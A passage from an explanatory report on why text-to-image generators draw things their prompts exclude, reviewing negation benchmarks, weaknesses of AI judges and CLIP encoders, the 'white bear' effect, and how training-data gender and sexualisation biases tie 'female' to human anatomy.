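Scores in four of the other categories fell by less, and depth rose slightly, from 41.7% to 44.0%. Materials dropped by 17 points, while near and far barely changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%. Models were already poor at placing objects near or far from each other, so that score had less room to fall. The smaller drop doesn't mean that they understand "not far from" better than "non-red".

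Elfatairy and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Of roughly 280,000 requirements that the pictures didn't meet, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden. Another 25.9% failed because a requested property or relation was missing. Most of the rest involved missing objects or too many of them.

Models did worse on prompts with more requirements. The best result for any model fell from 76.3% with one requirement to 8.4% with four, two of which were exclusions. A prompt for a lizard with a tail and a sword but no hair and no breasts has four requirements.

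### Who checks the pictures?

Having people judge pictures is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI model instead. That is risky here because the judge may also be bad at negation. Elfatairy and colleagues tested this in eight models that can answer questions about images, using 600 pictures, each labelled by three people. They worded the questions about exclusions in two ways. For a prompt that forbids a wooden bench, the first version was "is the bench wooden?" and the second "is the bench non-wooden?"

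All eight judges agreed less with people when the question contained the negation. Agreement fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A judge that handled the negation correctly would give opposite answers to the question with and without it. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the eight, changed its answer 77.5% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 40.7%.

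A judge that overlooks "non-" makes the same mistake as an image model that overlooks it, so it may approve exactly the pictures that are wrong. Asking a judge whether the picture matches the whole negated prompt didn't help, and agreement with people never rose above 48.4 points. This is a reason to distrust any failure rate measured this way.

Both benchmarks avoid the problem by checking only whether things are present. If the prompt says "unlit lamp", Gautam and colleagues' programs check for a lit one. Elfatairy and colleagues use an object detector and separate programs for colour, material and depth, then apply a fixed rule to turn the measurements into a pass or a fail.

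That method scored 72.0 points for agreement with the majority of the human labels, about the same as much larger judges. It passed 36.8% of the 600 pictures, slightly more than the 34.3% that people passed, so overly strict software can't explain the high failure rates.

When two objects are at a similar depth, the scoring software can't determine which is in front, so an image passes by default if its prompt forbade placing one in front of the other. More than half of the passes for forbidden depth relations happened this way. This largely explains why depth was the only category where models seemed to follow exclusions better than requests.

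### Are newer models better?

Commercial models have improved, at least on the exclusions that people have retested. Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT-4o three chances at each picture, describing the problem after each wrong attempt. Davis (2025), in a report with the same title, repeated the tests eight months later. Two of the prompts exclude a part outright, and two others require the model to take away a part in order to replace it:

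| Prompt | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A violin with strings but no bridge | Bridge in all three pictures | Correct at the first try |
| A white bicycle with no wheels | Still had wheels after a correction | Front wheel at first, then trouble with the chain |
| A rabbit with human ears | Wrong three times | Correct at the second try |
| An airplane with eagle's wings | Wrong three times | Wrong three times, with both kinds of wings |

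ChatGPT failed 11 of the 17 prompts in the first round. In the second, it failed only four of those 11, plus one new prompt that Davis had added. For the violin prompt, ChatGPT's 2024 replies correctly described the strings lying flat against the body, but the pictures still showed a bridge. The language model had apparently interpreted the request correctly, but the image generator hadn't carried it out.

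Between the two rounds, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's own image generation, which may explain much of the improvement. But these are single conversations judged by one person, and replacing a body part could still fail, as it did with the airplane.

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* has better evidence of a gap between commercial and open models. Its prompts mention something the picture shouldn't show, such as something a character is only thinking about or part of a figure of speech. In one experiment, the prompts also ended with "No {target} should appear in the image", with {target} replaced by the name of the thing.

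For prompts about mental states, GPT-Image-1.5 drew the forbidden thing 89% of the time without the ban and 14% with it. For figures of speech, the ban cut the rate from 57% to 8%. Among five open models, the ban barely changed the rate for mental states, from 86% to 85%, and raised it for figures of speech, from 54% to 66%.

That last result is the closest anyone has come to measuring a ban that backfires. But the original prompts already named the thing once and the ban named it again, so this isn't quite a comparison between banning something and never mentioning it. Each model also made only one picture per prompt.

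For open models, the 85% is close to the 87.3% that people saw in the T2I-NSI pictures. The two studies seem to contradict each other on GPT-Image-1.5, which had a success rate of 1.58% in T2I-NSI. Most of the difference probably comes from T2I-NSI's faulty labels, but the prompts matter too. A separate sentence that bans one object is about as clear as an exclusion can be, while many T2I-NSI prompts rely on a word like "unlit" or forbid a relation between objects. OpenAI's system may also rewrite the prompt before drawing, which Conwell and colleagues showed can help a lot.

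GPT-Image-1.5 is no longer new, and neither benchmark tested its successors. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a collection of 801 very hard prompts, provides the closest results for newer models. None of its nine categories is negation, but one contains prompts that contradict common knowledge, such as a football team celebrating its defeat. Like the lizard prompt, these require the model to depart from what usually appears together.

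OpenAI's models have improved steadily in that category. GPT-Image-1 met every requirement for 7.0% of the prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 for 10.1%, GPT-Image-2 for 14.0% and GPT-Image-2.5 for 23.0%. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the image models, with 27.8%. When Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, its result rose to 33.0%. Newer models may well be better at leaving things out too, but these figures don't show whether they are.

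### The missing test for gendered anatomy

Neither T2I-NSI nor NegT2IBench tests gendered anatomy. Elfatairy and colleagues excluded people from their list of objects and tested only colours, materials and spatial or size relations. Gautam and colleagues used a catalogue made up mainly of items such as furniture, buildings, vehicles, plants and clothing. In one example, the prompt forbids a tiger in a jungle clearing, and FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 both left the tiger out. Omitting a whole animal is very different from drawing a tigress without a woman's chest.

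The elephant without tusks is a closer match, because tusks are a body part that the animal's name strongly suggests. The tusks appeared almost every time, but the test was done in 2024 and covered only 15 pictures. Judging by the larger tests, an open model would probably draw the lizard with breasts in most pictures. There is too little evidence for even a rough estimate for a current commercial model.

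A proper test would be hard to build. The T2I-NSI method needs a matching prompt that asks for the forbidden feature, and a commercial filter might refuse to draw a female lizard with breasts, just as Adobe's filter rejected the word. Software that reliably finds cups and benches may not recognise a woman's chest under scales or armour, so people would have to do much of the checking. They would also have to discard every picture that shows only the lizard's head.

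## Why does the word "no" have so little effect?

The usual explanation starts with the training data, where captions describe what a picture shows and seldom mention what it lacks. A photograph of a lizard might be captioned "lizard on a rock", but hardly anyone would add that the lizard has no hair. A model can therefore train on thousands of pictures of hairless lizards without the phrase "no hair" appearing in any of their captions.

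### Captions rarely mention what is missing

Kulkarni's *Generative Image Models do NOT "Know" how to interpret "No"*, a student poster from Arizona State University, reports that less than 0.7% of captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web, contain negation words. The figure comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), who counted 2.91 million such captions out of 414 million in *Know "No" Better*. That is 0.704%, so "about 0.7%" would be more accurate. Two larger collections had slightly higher shares, 0.75% for DataComp-1B and 0.93% for LAION-2B.

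Even these figures overstate the number of useful examples, because many of the captions negate something that no picture could show. One caption in LAION-400M, beside a picture of ribs, reads "You will NOT fail with this technique". Another is about how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". At best, a model could learn from these captions that "not" has nothing to do with what is in the picture.

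Captions do describe absence with other words, such as "bald", "empty" and "barefoot". Each of these describes a recognisable look, so a model can learn it like any other adjective. That may be why the open models that Gautam and colleagues tested did better with opposites than with plain exclusions.

LAION-400M is only a stand-in for the data behind many image generators. Researchers have used it to train public copies of CLIP, but the early Stable Diffusion models use OpenAI's original CLIP as their text encoder, and OpenAI never released the captions used to train it.

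### How CLIP can learn without using "no"

The rarity of "no" in captions can't be the whole explanation, because "axolotl" is surely much rarer and can still change a picture completely. The way CLIP learns matters too.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that does the same for a caption. They learn from batches of captioned pictures. Real batches are very large, but suppose that one contains only four pictures, with these captions:

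- "a lizard on a rock"
- "a woman with long hair"
- "a street with no cars"
- "a bowl of fruit"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software scores the similarity between every picture and every caption, which makes 16 scores here. It turns each picture's four scores into probabilities and penalises the model if the right caption gets a low one, then does the same for each caption across the four pictures. It then adjusts both networks slightly to raise the scores of the four correct pairs and lower the other twelve, and moves on to the next batch.

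Now suppose that the text encoder ignores "no" completely and treats the third caption as "street, cars". The picture has no cars in it, but it does have a street, and no other caption mentions one. Say the right caption scores 6 and the other three score 0. A caption's probability is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four captions:

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3) ≈ 0.993

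The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 0.007. Learning what "no" means could hardly lower it.

The result changes if "a street with cars", with a picture to match, takes the place of the bowl of fruit. An encoder that ignores "no" gives both street captions a score of 6, so the right one gets only half the probability:

e⁶ / (2e⁶ + 2) ≈ 0.499

The penalty is now about 0.70, almost a hundred times higher. The two captions differ only in the word "no", so the encoder has to use that word to lower the penalty.

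Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) write in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that pairs differing only in a word like "no" rarely land in the same training batch, however large the batch. A model can therefore usually match pictures to captions by their nouns alone. Researchers call this treating the caption as a "bag of words", in which "no" is just another word and doesn't correspond to anything visible.

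Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, measured something close to this. They paired abstract words with concrete ones, such as "wisdom" and "shoe", and put "not" between them. Then they compared CLIP's embedding of the whole phrase with sums and differences of the embeddings of its parts. On this scale, 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction:

| "Wisdom not shoe" compared with | Average similarity over all word pairs |
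|---|---|
| "wisdom" minus "shoe" | 0.273 |
| "wisdom" plus "shoe" | 0.792 |
| "wisdom" plus "not" plus "shoe" | 0.859 |

Given the phrase "wisdom not shoe", CLIP's encoder comes much closer to adding the shoe than to subtracting it. The phrase is unusual English, so this test may make CLIP look worse than a test with a proper sentence would.

### Worse than guessing

Alhamoud and colleagues built a larger test, NegBench, with 79,000 examples based on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, a model has to find a picture matching a description that excludes something. In the other, it has to choose the correct caption for a picture from four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

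In the search task, adding an exclusion to descriptions of everyday photographs made the right picture appear among the top five results only about seven percentage points less often for three ordinary versions of CLIP. But the rest of the description usually identifies the picture, so this is poor evidence that the models can interpret the exclusion. Alhamoud and colleagues also generated 10,000 pairs of pictures, with a certain object in only one picture of each pair. On these, results fell by as much as 23 points, and by 18 even for ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation.

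The captions task was harder still, and the best of the five main CLIP versions scored 39%. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described what was in the picture, but 3% of the time when it described what was missing.

A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, and it can be explained by models matching the nouns in a caption to the objects in an image. For a photograph of a cat, the correct caption might be "This image does not include a dog" and a wrong one "This image does not include a cat". A model that matches nouns picks the wrong caption because it mentions a cat. Most of the models often made this kind of mistake. Larger models did no better, although the largest had about seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

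### Is the information there at all?

CLIP retains some information about the word "no". Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using only the numbers inside CLIP's text encoder. At the encoder's fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time for all three versions of CLIP tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier only had to detect that a caption contained a negation, not identify what was negated.

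Their second step is more informative. The classifier's weights define a direction in the embedding space, and Sammani and colleagues nudged the embeddings of negated searches that way:

new embedding = (1 − α) × old embedding + α × direction × length of old embedding

Results were best with α at 0.13, and larger nudges made them worse. On 900 short searches, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, the top result was right 54.3% of the time, up from 44.9%. A version of CLIP retrained on a synthetic dataset of 12 million examples reached 53.1%.

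The nudge is the same whether the search excludes a cashier or a fridge, which suggests the embedding already contains some information about which object the "no" applies to. But captions with "no" may go with emptier pictures, in which case the nudge would simply favour pictures with less in them.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a rival to the data explanation: a proof that CLIP's embeddings can't represent negation accurately whatever the training data. The best embedding for "no lizard" would point directly away from pictures of lizards, and the best one for "no cat" directly away from pictures of cats. Reversing both embeddings leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "no lizard" and "no cat" would be as similar as "lizard" and "cat". The proof requires them to be more similar than that, which makes sense because most pictures contain neither animal.

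The proof concerns a single embedding for a whole caption. Stable Diffusion receives a separate embedding for each piece of the prompt, so the same limit may not apply to it. The results from NegBench and the nudging experiment may not apply to image generators either, because they test how well CLIP finds or labels pictures. A more direct test is to put a better text encoder into an image generator.

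### Repairing the text encoder

Park, Lee and colleagues did this with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 229,000 extra captioned pictures. For most of them, a language model read a caption and named something likely to be in the scene. If a second model confirmed that the picture didn't show it, the language model added its absence to the caption. The remaining captions came from picture questions whose answer was "no". These added negated actions and properties, such as "not swimming".

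The team trained only the text encoder and left the rest of Stable Diffusion alone. The results look very different depending on the test:

| Test | Stable Diffusion version | Original encoder | NegationCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 varied prompts with exclusions | 1.4 | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| The same prompts | XL | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| Ten prompts for a scene without a certain object | Not specified | 20% | 94% |
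| NegT2IBench, all prompts | 1.5 | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| NegT2IBench, prompts with a single exclusion | 1.5 | 44.1% | 44.3% |

The first three rows are the developers' own results, and the last two come from Elfatairy and colleagues. The comparison in the last two rows isn't quite fair to NegationCLIP, because it ran with a guidance setting of 7.5 while the original encoder ran with 9.0. This setting controls how strongly classifier-free guidance pushes the picture towards the prompt, so the lower value could have hidden a real gain. Elfatairy and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

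The tests also have different requirements. The ten prompts in the third row only require the generator to leave out one object, while NegT2IBench never excludes a whole object and fails any picture that is missing a requested one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is bad at including every requested object with either encoder. The 107 prompts are more varied, but mPLUG, the AI model that judged the pictures, is unreliable. When Elfatairy and colleagues checked it on their own pictures, it scored only 16 points for agreement with people, against 72 for their own software.

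A better encoder probably helps Stable Diffusion leave out whole objects, but there is little sign that it helps with properties such as colour. Park, Lee and colleagues report failures that are more relevant to the lizard. NegationCLIP still had trouble with "a city without buildings" and "a museum without exhibits", where the excluded thing is strongly associated with the scene. The researchers suspect that the generators had seen few such pictures in training, and changing the text encoder would not fix that.

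Other repairs have had mixed results. Putting ConCLIP's encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the score on the 107 prompts from 29.5% to 24.3%. Alhamoud and colleagues found that ConCLIP gives nearly the same embedding to every negated caption, so the embedding reflects the "no" but not what is excluded. When they retrained CLIP on about 70 million synthetic captions, its score at choosing captions rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. *Not Just What's There* (2026) leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a module that pushes the embedding away from the excluded thing, more strongly for "no" than for "may not be".

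### Why a language model doesn't solve the problem

Many newer generators use language models as text encoders, and they still draw what the user asked them to leave out. This happens even though the shortcut that works for CLIP should work much less well for language models, which learn from ordinary text, where "no" is common and often changes what comes next.

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* tested five open image models on prompts rewritten by two language models. One original prompt asked for a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". Ideogram's rewriter tended to remove any mention of the forbidden thing, which then appeared in at most 11% of each image model's pictures. Qwen-Image's official rewriter tended to keep the exclusion and state it explicitly. With those rewrites, Qwen-Image drew the forbidden thing in 81% of pictures, up from 64% without them. The rewriter had evidently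 preserved the exclusion, which suggests that the fault lies in the image generator.

One reason may be that a language model can't represent the absence of hair without representing hair. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested how easily a concept could be recovered from the numbers inside language models. Recovery was easiest when the text simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when the text said to suppress it, and far harder when the text never mentioned it. A chatbot needs to represent the concept to keep track of what to avoid, but in an image generator, the part that draws receives numbers that still encode hair.

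That part also learned from captioned pictures. If few captions exclude anything, it has had little practice at turning "no hair" into a bald head.

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* also measures attention inside three generators, including Qwen-Image. For each prompt that mentions something without asking for it, the researchers wrote a version that does ask for it, such as changing "His vest is as green as a cucumber" to "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". The word for the unwanted thing received 83% to 90% as much attention as the same word in a direct request. Words such as "no", "like" and "hidden", which should have kept the thing out or changed how it appeared, received only 60% to 76% as much attention as an ordinary word.

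Unwanted things also appeared more often when their names got more attention, and less often when the restricting words got more. This fits the idea that the generator underuses "no", but it doesn't prove it. A language model mixes information between words, so its embedding of "horse" may already reflect the "no" in front of it. The generator could then give "horse" high attention and still leave the horse out. The averages also cover comparisons, thoughts and hidden objects, not only negation.

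Models that handle both text and pictures still have trouble with negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of these models, which did much worse on negated questions about pictures than on the original questions. Results first fell and then improved as model size increased, so larger encoders may eventually help.

### Does naming a thing make it more likely to appear?

People who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of it more, and several researchers have named a similar problem in AI models after this effect. Hwang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts such as "draw wisdom without shoe" and found the forbidden object in 75.54% of the pictures. Pictures of wisdom rarely contain shoes, so naming the shoe probably put it there. But Hwang and colleagues didn't test prompts that left out the object's name, so they couldn't measure how much difference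 the word made.

The missing control is the one that Gautam and colleagues' test also lacked, a prompt that never mentions the forbidden thing:

effect of the ban = rate when forbidden − rate when never mentioned

A ban has backfired if the forbidden feature appears more often than when the prompt doesn't mention it. Suppose that hair appears in 30% of pictures when the prompt doesn't mention it, 60% when the prompt forbids it and 95% when the prompt asks for it. The ban seems to work fairly well compared with the request, but it has doubled the share of pictures with hair.

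*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* includes nearly this control, and it is a more direct test than the experiment with added bans in the same study. The researchers replaced the name of the forbidden thing with a blank and counted how often the thing still appeared:

| Model | Appears when forbidden by name | Appears when a blank replaces the name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 1% |
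| OmniGen2 | 51% | 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 3% |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 2% |

For the five open models at the top, naming an object to forbid it clearly makes it more likely to appear. They almost never draw a horse in a bathroom until the prompt forbids one. The prompt with the blank still contains the word "no", so it isn't a perfect control, but that can hardly explain differences this large. For GPT-Image-1.5, naming the object made no difference. The three commercial systems rewrite prompts before drawing, and they may have done well simply because this removed the horse from the prompt.

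These exclusions were easy because a bathroom is unlikely to contain a horse anyway. On 62 prompts written by real users, GPT-Image-1.5 drew the forbidden thing 28% of the time, Nano Banana 38% and Ideogram 55%. People often forbid things that would otherwise be likely to appear, and these prompts were not also tested with the forbidden thing left blank. The higher rates could therefore come from naming the thing, from its strong association with the rest of the scene, or from both.

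*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which introduces a method for removing unwanted content, reports that FLUX-dev left out the unwanted thing in 14.38% of cases with the original prompts. Adding "without" and the name of the thing reduced this to 3.88%, so the unwanted thing appeared even more often. Because it already appeared in about 86% of pictures, the original prompts must have named it or strongly implied it. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding the phrase, but not necessarily the effect of mentioning something for the first time.

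The comparison with white bears has limits. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that language models become more likely to output a word after being told not to mention it, but *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* didn't consistently find that suppressing a concept makes it stronger than mentioning it. In image generators, a ban can backfire without any such rebound. If "no horse" works mostly like "horse", the ban will add horses to scenes that had none.

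For the lizard, the effect of an exclusion may depend on how often the prompt already produces the feature. If "a female lizard warrior" rarely produces hair, adding "no hair" could put hair in the picture. If the word "female" already produces breasts most of the time, "no breasts" can't make them much more common, though the FLUX-dev result suggests it might still have a small effect in that direction.

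## How does training data tie "female" to a human body?

Most pictures with "female" in their captions probably show women, so a model trained on them learns to draw women's features when a prompt contains that word. The strength of this association is a conditional frequency, the share of pictures with a given word in their captions that show a given feature.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures with "female" in their captions, and 970 of them show women. A much larger collection might also have 50 pictures captioned "female lizard warrior", 45 of them (90%) with breasts. If only 20 of 200 pictures captioned just "lizard warrior" have breasts, adding "female" raises the frequency from 10% to 90%.

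A model that reproduces these proportions will draw breasts on nine out of ten female lizard warriors, which is wrong for a user who wants a flat chest. Further training on the same pictures wouldn't help, because the model's output already matches their proportions.

Adding "no human features" to the prompt may not help much. Captions rarely state what an image leaves out, so the model has to rely on captions that describe the character without any exclusions, and most of those are paired with images that show breasts.

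Three features of the training data probably strengthen the link between "female" and a woman's body. Captions state a subject's sex mostly when the subject is a person, web pictures of women are often sexualised, and human artists give breasts to female reptiles and robots.

### Captions mention sex mostly for people

The most thorough count of people in a public training collection comes from Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They ran detection software on the 376 million pictures still online when they collected them. It found about 200 million people who were large enough in the picture to judge, of whom 42% looked like men and 35% like women. Two people checked 648 of the labels and never found a man labelled as a woman or the reverse, though they sometimes thought the software should have left the gender open.

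Those people appear in 108 million pictures, or about 29% of the total, so most of the collection shows no recognisable person. Some animal captions also contain the word "female", which birdwatchers and spider enthusiasts use often. The invented 970 out of 1,000 could therefore be too high. Anyone could find the real number by searching the captions for "female" and counting how many of the matching pictures contain one of the detected people.

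Captions also mention gender unevenly. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined captions for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion's training data. The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected.

Artists may usually caption a lizard warrior with no visible sex as "lizard warrior", even if they think of her as female. They have more reason to add "female" when they have drawn breasts. Flat-chested female lizards could then be fairly common in the pictures but rare among those captioned "female". Nobody seems to have checked this for fantasy art.

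Models appear to treat men as the default. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) compared 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures of "a person" with the model's pictures of men and women. The average similarity was 0.64 for men and 0.59 for women, on a scale where 1 means identical. The gap is small, but it is consistent with the Aztec leopard coming out male when the prompt didn't include the word "male".

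### Sexualised pictures of women

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, audited LAION-400M soon after its release. When they used a public search page for the collection, ordinary words such as "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") brought up pornography. The page used CLIP to choose the results, so they could partly reflect CLIP's own associations.

Birhane and colleagues searched the collection's captions for certain words and counted how many of the matches also had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the picture's web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun". The collection's creators had put the share of such material in the whole collection below 1%.

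The word count is crude because "hot" also occurs in captions about food and weather, and if the software matched parts of words, it would have counted every "photo". Birhane and colleagues call for more sophisticated methods. They didn't run the same count for words that refer to men, so the figures don't measure how much more sexualised pictures of women are than pictures of men.

A comparison with men is available for CLIP. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine versions of it. They collected 20 pictures each of female and male chief executives, doctors and scientists, and left out any that were sexually suggestive. They then measured how similar CLIP's embedding of each picture was to 30 sexual phrases, such as "a person to kiss", and to 30 phrases about the profession:

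association = average similarity to the sexual phrases − average similarity to the profession phrases

The effect size is the women's average minus the men's, divided by the standard deviation over all 40 pictures. For chief executives it reached 1.20 (0.80 counts as large), and the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine models. It was significant in seven models for doctors and three for scientists.

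Since none of the pictures was suggestive, the difference must come from what CLIP had learned. But a woman's picture also scores higher if CLIP connects it less strongly with "chief executive", even if it connects it no more strongly with sex.

Ghosh and Caliskan studied generated pictures instead, asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a front-facing photo of a woman" from various countries and running the results through software that detects sexual content. The average score was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) warns that such detectors tend to flag women more than men, but that can't explain a difference between groups of women. The words around "woman" evidently affect how much it sexualises a picture, as Dinkar and colleagues also found with unflattering traits.

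Some models put women's anatomy on men. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts that included requests for nude men. More than half of those pictures cut the body off at the waist, but some of the others gave the man female genitals (12% of images). Schneider and Hagendorff infer that the models had trained on more pictures of nude women than of nude men.

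This is the closest these audits come to anatomy that contradicts the prompt, because a request for a man produced a woman's body part. Schneider and Hagendorff didn't examine any training data, so the explanation is a guess based on the output. The pattern was clearest in Epic Realism and Dream Shaper, two modified versions that users share online, so any pictures their makers added may matter more than the original collection. MIT Technology Review made a similar inference when it linked its reporter's topless avatars, 16 out of 100, to the sexualised pictures in LAION-5B.

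### What happens when the data change

One way to test such inferences is to change the training data and retrain the model. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose*, using collections of about 8 million pictures with between 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures. "Unsafe" covered nudity and sexual content, but also violence, weapons and other categories. The researchers kept the model's design and training settings the same, then generated 10,000 pictures with each version.

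The share of unsafe results rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. The increase came entirely from the 9,000 prompts that the researchers chose to provoke unsafe pictures. About 1% of results from the 1,000 ordinary prompts were unsafe, no matter how many unsafe pictures the model had trained on.

If the finding carries over to ordinary prompts like "a female lizard warrior", pornography that makes up a few percent of the training data may have little to do with why models give the lizard breasts. That would be a problem for the simplest explanation, that models draw breasts because the web is full of naked women.

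However, the experiment would miss much of what bothers the user. A lizard with large breasts under a breastplate isn't unsafe by the four detectors' usual standards, so it would count as a success. The training pictures also came from other image generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney, and may still have linked "female" to a certain body shape after the researchers removed every unsafe picture.

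The results also show that a feature's frequency in the training data doesn't fully determine how often it appears in the output. In the original collection, 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, and weapons made up 37.5% of those. The model trained on this collection produced 4.1 percentage points more unsafe results than a model trained on no unsafe pictures, but weapons accounted for only 0.8 of those points. Some features evidently pass from data to output much more easily than others, and nobody knows how easily breasts on a lizard would do so.

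### Breasts that artists drew

Even a collection without sexualised photographs could teach a model to put breasts on lizards, because people have been drawing lizards with breasts for years. In *Inappropriate breasts on female monsters*, a thread on the EN World forum, Elderbrain objected that breasts looked goofy on the dragonborn of Dungeons & Dragons, who are upright, dragon-like people that hatch from eggs.

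In the replies, one user suggested that artists might draw dragonborn with breasts because many women find it easier to identify with a character whose sex a human can recognise, but wasn't sure this was true. Another said the publisher's market research had found that players preferred dragonborn with breasts, but gave no source. A science teacher pointed out that biology can't settle the question, since dragonborn don't exist.

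The thread is good evidence that the convention exists and that players disagree about it, but poor evidence of how common it is. One participant could remember only a single picture of a dragonborn with prominent breasts in the game's fourth edition, and thought the whole argument concerned three pictures at most. Training collections also contain fan art, commissions and pictures from other games, which could follow the convention more or less often.

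Film robots follow the same convention. The robot in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) has metal breasts, although a machine, like a lizard, has no use for them. In both cases the breasts signal to the audience that the character is female, and an artist who leaves them out needs another way to show it.

This skew differs from the problem with pornography because the caption is accurate. The picture does show a female dragonborn with breasts. Removing explicit pictures from the data would leave most of these drawings in place.

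### How closely do models follow their data?

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test whether the captions predict what a model draws. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they found the pictures whose captions contain the word. Among those that show only men or only women, they calculated the share that show women. They then used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to make 100 usable pictures for most of the words and calculated the same share.

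The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, so a straight line based on the captions accounts for about 64% (0.80 squared) of the differences between words. For CLIP, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on which test pictures the researchers used.

These figures are high for such a simple count, which makes it hard to argue that the associations come from anywhere but the data. Stable Diffusion was trained on a larger collection than Girrbach and colleagues labelled, which may have lowered the match somewhat. But the test runs in the opposite direction from the lizard problem, because it predicts a gender from a word such as "sailor", while the lizard prompt starts with a gender and gets a body.

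Later models have similar associations. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues tested five versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 on 3,217 prompts about people, almost none of which mentioned gender. In the generated images, women made up on average about 88% of the people caring for babies and 2% of those playing football.

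A common objection is that models exaggerate their data instead of copying it. If so, the proportions in the captions would understate the problem, and even a balanced collection might produce a skewed model. Seshadri and colleagues tested this for occupations. They measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures and in the training pictures, then subtracted:

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

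For engineers, 25% of the training pictures showed women, but only 10% of the generated ones did, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification over all 62 occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points.

Seshadri and colleagues then noticed that they were comparing different kinds of text. Their prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, while more than half of the captions did. Among the captions for engineers that didn't mention gender, only 10% of the pictures showed women, exactly the share that the model had generated. The closer the captions and prompts were to each other, the more of the amplification disappeared:

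| Text used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The training captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 points |

Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. The same could easily happen with lizards. Suppose 60% of the female lizards in a collection of pictures have breasts, but the figure is 90% among those with "female" in their captions. If a model prompted for a "female lizard" draws breasts 90% of the time, it would seem to exaggerate compared with the whole collection, even though it matches the rate in the pictures captioned like the prompt.

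The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Two of the four prompts behind the 4.35-point average still showed amplification that chance couldn't explain. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) also found that the same trained model can produce more or less bias than its training data contain, depending on the settings used to generate the picture.

Some tests used small models trained on pictures with a known bias, such as handwritten digits that nearly always appear on a certain background colour. With weak classifier-free guidance, the usual colour appeared less often than in the data, and with strong guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, it appeared more often. More steps also increased the bias in some tests. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lawyers, the share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on the number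 of steps.

The invented 90% is therefore only a starting point, and at a high guidance setting the same model might draw breasts on nearly every female lizard warrior. If strong guidance also increases the bias here, users who raise the setting to make the model follow the prompt more closely could get more of the anatomy they are trying to avoid.

### When an association overrides the prompt

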